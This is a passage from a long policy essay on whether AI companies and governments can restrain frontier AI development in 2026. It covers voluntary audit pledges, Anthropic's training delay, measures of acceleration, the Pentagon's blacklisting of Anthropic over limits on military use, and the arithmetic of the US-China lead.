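| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
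| Bring in minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the pledges limits how fast a company may improve its models, which may be why Huang could sign less than three weeks after opposing Amodei's plan. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

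Even so, a dated promise is easier to check than a general one. By February, reporters will be able to ask six companies for the name of an auditor. The auditors' independence will be harder to judge, because each will work for a company that chose it and could replace it.

Global coordination made less progress. Soon after the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

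### Anthropic's November delay

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators for companies at or near the frontier. By Parekh's account, testers could block a model's training as well as its release. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

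Anthropic also took several steps on its own. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November until at least January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable, though safety researchers may use it. Dozens of employees had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving. The pause in general releases will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse.

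The delay is better evidence of restraint than the August pauses, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also said he could extend the delay if Anthropic had not made enough progress on safety by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

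The other two measures probably set the company back less. Anthropic had released its newest models only three weeks before it paused releases, so it still had new models to sell. How much the 14-day wait slows the company depends on how often it trains a model that advances the frontier. If it did so every 90 days, the wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about 16% of the time. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out between two thirds and all of the time. In either case, the company could keep using the previous model.

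Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. That description is honest, but it doesn't help a rival decide whether to slow down too. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its own calls for guardrails in November, though such calls do not amount to a matching delay.

Companies can't agree to limit the pace of AI progress unless they agree how to measure it. OpenAI helped with that measurement in November by publishing a record of how well successive models predict text they have not seen before. Amodei credited the record as a measure of capability.

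### How fast the companies were moving

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup. The data cover mid-August to late October, which includes the weeks before and after Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

This shows that a company can keep accelerating while it waits for others, even when its chief executive considers the race dangerous. He did not necessarily break a promise, because his September essay committed Anthropic to evaluators, not to a slower pace.

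OpenAI was accelerating too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR found from OpenAI's own record that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The measure covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show that the models were becoming useful seven times as fast.

Both companies have also published figures on how much of their work AI does:

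- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May, and over 90% in September.
- In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.
- In October OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

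Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since engineers who use AI may write code they wouldn't have written before, and eight times the code has not brought eight times the improvement. METR's factor of two is more informative because it measures what the models can do. But all these figures show the same trend.

The November delay lasted six weeks, and Anthropic did not stop all development during it. Even if it had, the company would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at last year's speed, if it now works twice as fast. That is 77% more than in the whole of the previous year. A short delay may give safety researchers time they badly need, but it doesn't return the company to its 2025 pace.

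### Does the market reward safety?

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards caution, in what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates who value it choose Anthropic, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

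If this works, workers and customers act as third-party enforcers. Their influence could be strong, since a few experienced researchers can matter a great deal to a developer.

Some evidence supports this. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, 17 days before six companies agreed to hire auditors. But government pressure could also explain both cases, since governments had pressed companies for safety frameworks and the White House brought the six companies together. The six companies' agreement was also less demanding than Anthropic's promise, because an auditor who checks a company's controls need not have an employee's access to its research.

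Investors at least did not react badly to the November delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news in early trading, to $98.85, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. Some investors may have expected new laws to hurt Anthropic's rivals more, or thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

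Anthropic's wider success is harder to explain with the selection argument, which in its simplest form implies that a company known for caution will shrink. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

It is hard to know how much Anthropic was restraining itself, and so how much business it could have lost by doing so. Nine months before the share sale, the company had dropped its promise to pause. METR also found that it was speeding up. Anthropic may have succeeded because its models are good at writing code, and its caution may have done little to hold it back. To learn whether customers reward safety, a researcher would have to compare companies with equally capable models and different precautions, but no two developers are that similar.

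Amodei's mechanism also works better for some practices than for others. A job candidate can see that a company publishes risk reports, but not how carefully it monitors a training run. A rival can easily publish similar reports, but it could lose the lead if it copied a long delay. The race to the top may therefore spread limits that are easy to see and copy, but do little to spread those that would put a company at a disadvantage.

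The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so pushes other companies to race on both capabilities and safety. He considers this a bad trade if Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes they are. Amodei accepts part of the criticism, saying that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic does not have to lead, since Amodei also admits that the method works from second place. He adds that job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever they privately think.

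Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for coordination was "a genuine call to slow down". The November delay is some evidence against his view, although it may also have been a response to such criticism.

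### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because the company would benefit from it. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to its own advantage. A large developer can pay for lawyers, auditors and a safety department that a start-up may be unable to afford. Restricting development can also protect whichever company is ahead when the restriction begins.

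Amodei's main answer is to exempt small companies. His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on smaller developers. The exemption removes the threat to most start-ups, but it does not answer the charge as it applies to a company about to catch up, or to established rivals that would have to pay for precautions Anthropic already takes.

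His position on liability is more persuasive. He opposes giving companies immunity from lawsuits for obeying a safety law, and he wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite, because immunity and a single national rule would save it a lot of money. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also be hardest on whichever company was producing the strongest models.

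A rule can help the company that proposed it and still reduce the danger. The test is whether outsiders would enforce it against that company as strictly as against its rivals.

### What the law can enforce

The statement, the essays and the accord are not legally binding, but some statutes do bind AI companies and provide part of the third-party enforcement that warring parties usually lack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law makes voluntary promises binding, but companies still write them and can revise them, and enforcement gives them a reason to promise less. The fine is also tiny for a company that could raise $81 billion by selling shares, so bad publicity and the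 risk of other lawsuits may matter more.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine the companies that make them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do this to American companies because they want European customers, much as a neutral country can pressure a belligerent that needs its trade. But the law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover some of the summer's attacks.

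Antitrust law can make restraint harder. If several companies agree to release fewer or weaker products, customers lose the benefits of competition, and American law may treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade even if the companies meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

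Agreements to share safety research or report incidents carry less legal risk than agreements on how fast to improve models. Amodei says some of the coordination most useful for pacing would be legally difficult and need government support. Congress could provide that support by exempting such agreements or by imposing the same speed limit on every developer. Until then, the legally safest course is for each company to decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic in November.

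## States, armies and limits on military AI

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as customers they can penalize restraint as easily as reward it. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not allow two military uses of its models. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Department. This is the closest any case has come so far to showing whether a powerful customer selects against a restrained AI company, and what happens to the company's limits when it does.

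### From no military work to two exceptions

By then most of the industry had given up much broader limits. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse, and the Pentagon carried on with other companies, including Palantir. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, though it still forbade using its models to develop weapons. That November Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its own ban on military uses. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

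In these cases, the limits were abandoned. Google cited competition, but the military had also become a valuable customer. In 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic had loosened its rules too. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what the company allowed. Its terms for the military permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

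Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for objecting to mass surveillance and to fully autonomous weapons. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thinks such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Department improve them.

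Only the limit on surveillance is clearly restraint. A company that won't sell a weapon because it expects the weapon to fail is partly protecting the quality of its product, and that reason will disappear if the models become reliable.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include "any lawful use". According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, argued that no private company should control the US military's rules. Amodei agreed that the Department makes military decisions, but he and Michael disagreed about whether a supplier may decide in advance what it will not supply.

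Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

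Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum a few days later. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had taken the dispute to the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), media reports identified that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás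 Maduro. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The company could not change the model, shut it down or see what the military asked it. This also made Anthropic's limits weak, because they were promises in a contract and the company could not tell whether the military kept them.

### Did the limits reappear in OpenAI's contract?

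OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and on 2 March added stronger wording on surveillance.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" |
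| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law or Department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with purchased personal data |
| Ability to check | None | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud behind its own filters, with cleared staff involved |

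The limit on weapons came back in a weaker form, because it now depends on what the Department requires. OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. A later secretary could also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

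OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. In the wording it has published, the directive's date appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever law or policy requires, without giving a date. OpenAI's other safeguard is that its models run only in the cloud, while it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud restriction would rule out a drone that has lost its radio link, but perhaps not one that receives its targets from a distant data centre.

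The limit on surveillance survived better. It covers purchased data, which was Amodei's main example, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA cannot use OpenAI's services under this agreement. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow the military to collect data about Americans while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold. Records it later obtained through a lawsuit show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

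The Department's previous supplier had firm limits but no means of checking them, and the Department replaced it with OpenAI, which has looser limits and some means of checking. Whether Americans are better protected depends on how OpenAI uses its filters, which outsiders can't see. The next contracts may be looser still, because Toh and Mullins write that the Department's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models.

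It is also doubtful that the Department found Anthropic's limits intolerable. It had worked under them for about two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized it in public. If she is right, the case shows how this customer treated open defiance more than how customers in general treat restraint.

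### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the rulings reached conflicting results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin set aside the first designation. She found that it was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, and that the law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This designation rested on a 2018 law, which the majority read as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic can't alter a model the military already has. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the majority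 thought the military could not be expected to keep using an old one indefinitely. The majority also held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversion, not at a supplier that openly states what its product may not be used for. She also warned, according to Bot Mutiny, that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The ruling would then also threaten the limits in OpenAI's contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains about the uncertainty for contractors.

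On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

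The government's best argument is about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know beforehand whether a tool will work. Two clearly written limits need not cause much uncertainty, but Michael says Anthropic told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception approved. If that is accurate, Michael had reason to object to the arrangement, though not necessarily to blacklist the company.

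The courts may stop the government from punishing a restrained company, but even a complete victory in court would not make the military use Claude. Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its own AI supplier.

### What the dispute says about selection

Selection did happen in this market. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Late that month, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. Claude lost because the customer preferred other terms, and the customer may have accepted a worse product to get them. The selection argument usually describes systems that lose because they perform worse.

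Hegseth's ban on contractors also reversed the usual role of third-party enforcement. A neutral country that cuts off trade with a violator gives others a reason to show restraint, but the ban tried to penalize restraint financially, far beyond the military. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about being associated with it.

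But the company did not shrink. Lin blocked the measures within a month, and Anthropic had many other customers, as its record share sale in November confirmed. Even some government agencies, including the NSA, had reportedly begun using Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity work, by April. A company that sold mainly to the military could not have held out, so the dispute suggests that a supplier can keep a limit that a powerful customer opposes if it doesn't depend on that customer.

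### How far can democracies slow down?

When a state limits its own AI developers, the competitive pressure comes from rival states rather than customers. David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, has argued that China will not stop if the United States does, so slowing down would mostly let China catch up. This is the selection argument applied to countries. It relies on the assumptions that China's progress doesn't depend on America's and that losing the lead would be worse than the accidents a slower pace might prevent.

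Amodei accepts much of the first part. He wants to slow down, but without giving up the American lead, and this puts a ceiling on how much time democracies can gain without China's agreement. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, China continues at full speed, and American developers slow to a fraction r of that speed. The lead then shrinks by 1 − r months every month and is gone after

L / (1 − r)

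months. With a lead of six months and American developers at half speed, it lasts a year. In that year they make six months' progress, so they have gained six months for safety work. At any other speed the gain is the same, because it always equals the original lead.

Current estimates put the lead at under a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public American ones. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Finke assumed a gap of about seven months overall in the treaty proposal. The true gap may be wider, since these figures leave out unreleased American models. Still, a lead of three to seven months can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

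The ceiling rises if China slows down too, even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues expect China to slow if American developers do, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. If American developers halved their speed and China's fell by a quarter as a result, a six-month American lead would last two years and allow an extra year for safety work. Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on American models. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official called training on these models the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

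China also has less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This gap makes it harder for China to pull ahead after catching up, which weakens Sacks's argument a little. But the gap doesn't affect the ceiling if clever methods let Chinese developers stay close with fewer chips.

### Making restraint believable

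A longer lead would give democracies more time, but their rivals would also have more reason to fear them. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries would attack out of this fear only if they believed that AI can give one country overwhelming power, that the United States is about to get that power, and that it would use this power to destroy them.

A partly convincing promise could be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose an adversary thinks being destroyed would be four times as bad as fighting a war now, and that a war would certainly prevent it. It will then attack only if it thinks the chance of being destroyed is above 25%. If it gives each of the three beliefs a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the combined chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and it attacks. If American restraint lowers only the last figure, from 70% to 50%, the combined chance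 falls to 24.5% and it doesn't attack.

Patell and Guest describe two ways of lowering that figure. The first is a costly signal, an action that would be too damaging for a government with aggressive plans to take. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. They doubt that this would be enough by itself. American voters who gained from a broken promise to an enemy might not punish the president for it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country with overwhelming power may not need to care about those. The harm from breaking the promise has to exceed the gain, which could be enormous.

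The other way is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the attack very difficult or impossible rather than just expensive. It resembles destroying a stockpile of mines, except that much of the technology it needs does not exist yet. For the nearer term, they consider measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, using hardware that keeps models from having certain capabilities, and setting rules about who in government may use the most powerful systems. Their more speculative ideas include systems that would degrade automatically.

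The dispute with Anthropic makes the first of these harder to believe. A model that refuses to help destroy another state limits military use, and the Department has insisted on all lawful uses. A Chinese official who followed the case could reasonably conclude that the limit would last only until the military asked to remove it. Congress might help by writing the limit into law, because helping to destroy another state would then no longer be a lawful use.

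Patell and Guest also warn that rivals may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as evidence of American power. A company's restraint may therefore reassure China, or its recklessness alarm it, more than the company intends.

### Agreements, and what anyone can check

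Most of the limits governments have agreed on so far require them to give up little. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader was planning to hand that decision to AI, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

China's position on autonomous weapons follows the same pattern. In a 2018 paper for the talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, it described the weapons that concerned it by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would leave most military AI untouched. On civilian AI, China presents itself as the country that wants cooperation. In a July 2025 speech in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organization and warned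 that the technology could become limited to a few countries and companies. It is easy for a country that is behind to make such statements, since shared rules would bind the leader more. This autumn, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

Smaller coalitions have made agreements without the two main rivals. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A warning system can be useful even if some countries stay out, but a limit on the pace of AI development would do little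 without the two leading countries.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if they joined. Foreign governments can find large data centres, but they can't yet reliably tell what the chips inside are doing. Limits on military use are harder to check than limits on training. Anthropic sold Claude to its own country's military but couldn't see what the military did with it. OpenAI can see more only because it runs the models itself, and no army would let a foreign inspector do that.

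An army may not be able to verify how the models it buys will behave. At a hearing in July, government lawyers said AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers were arguing the government's side, and the Department does test each new version of Claude before using it. But if it can't be sure how a model from a cooperative American supplier will behave, it is very unlikely to be able to confirm that a Chinese model contains a promised limit. For now, a treaty would probably have to restrict things that inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres, and rely on trust for how armies use the software.
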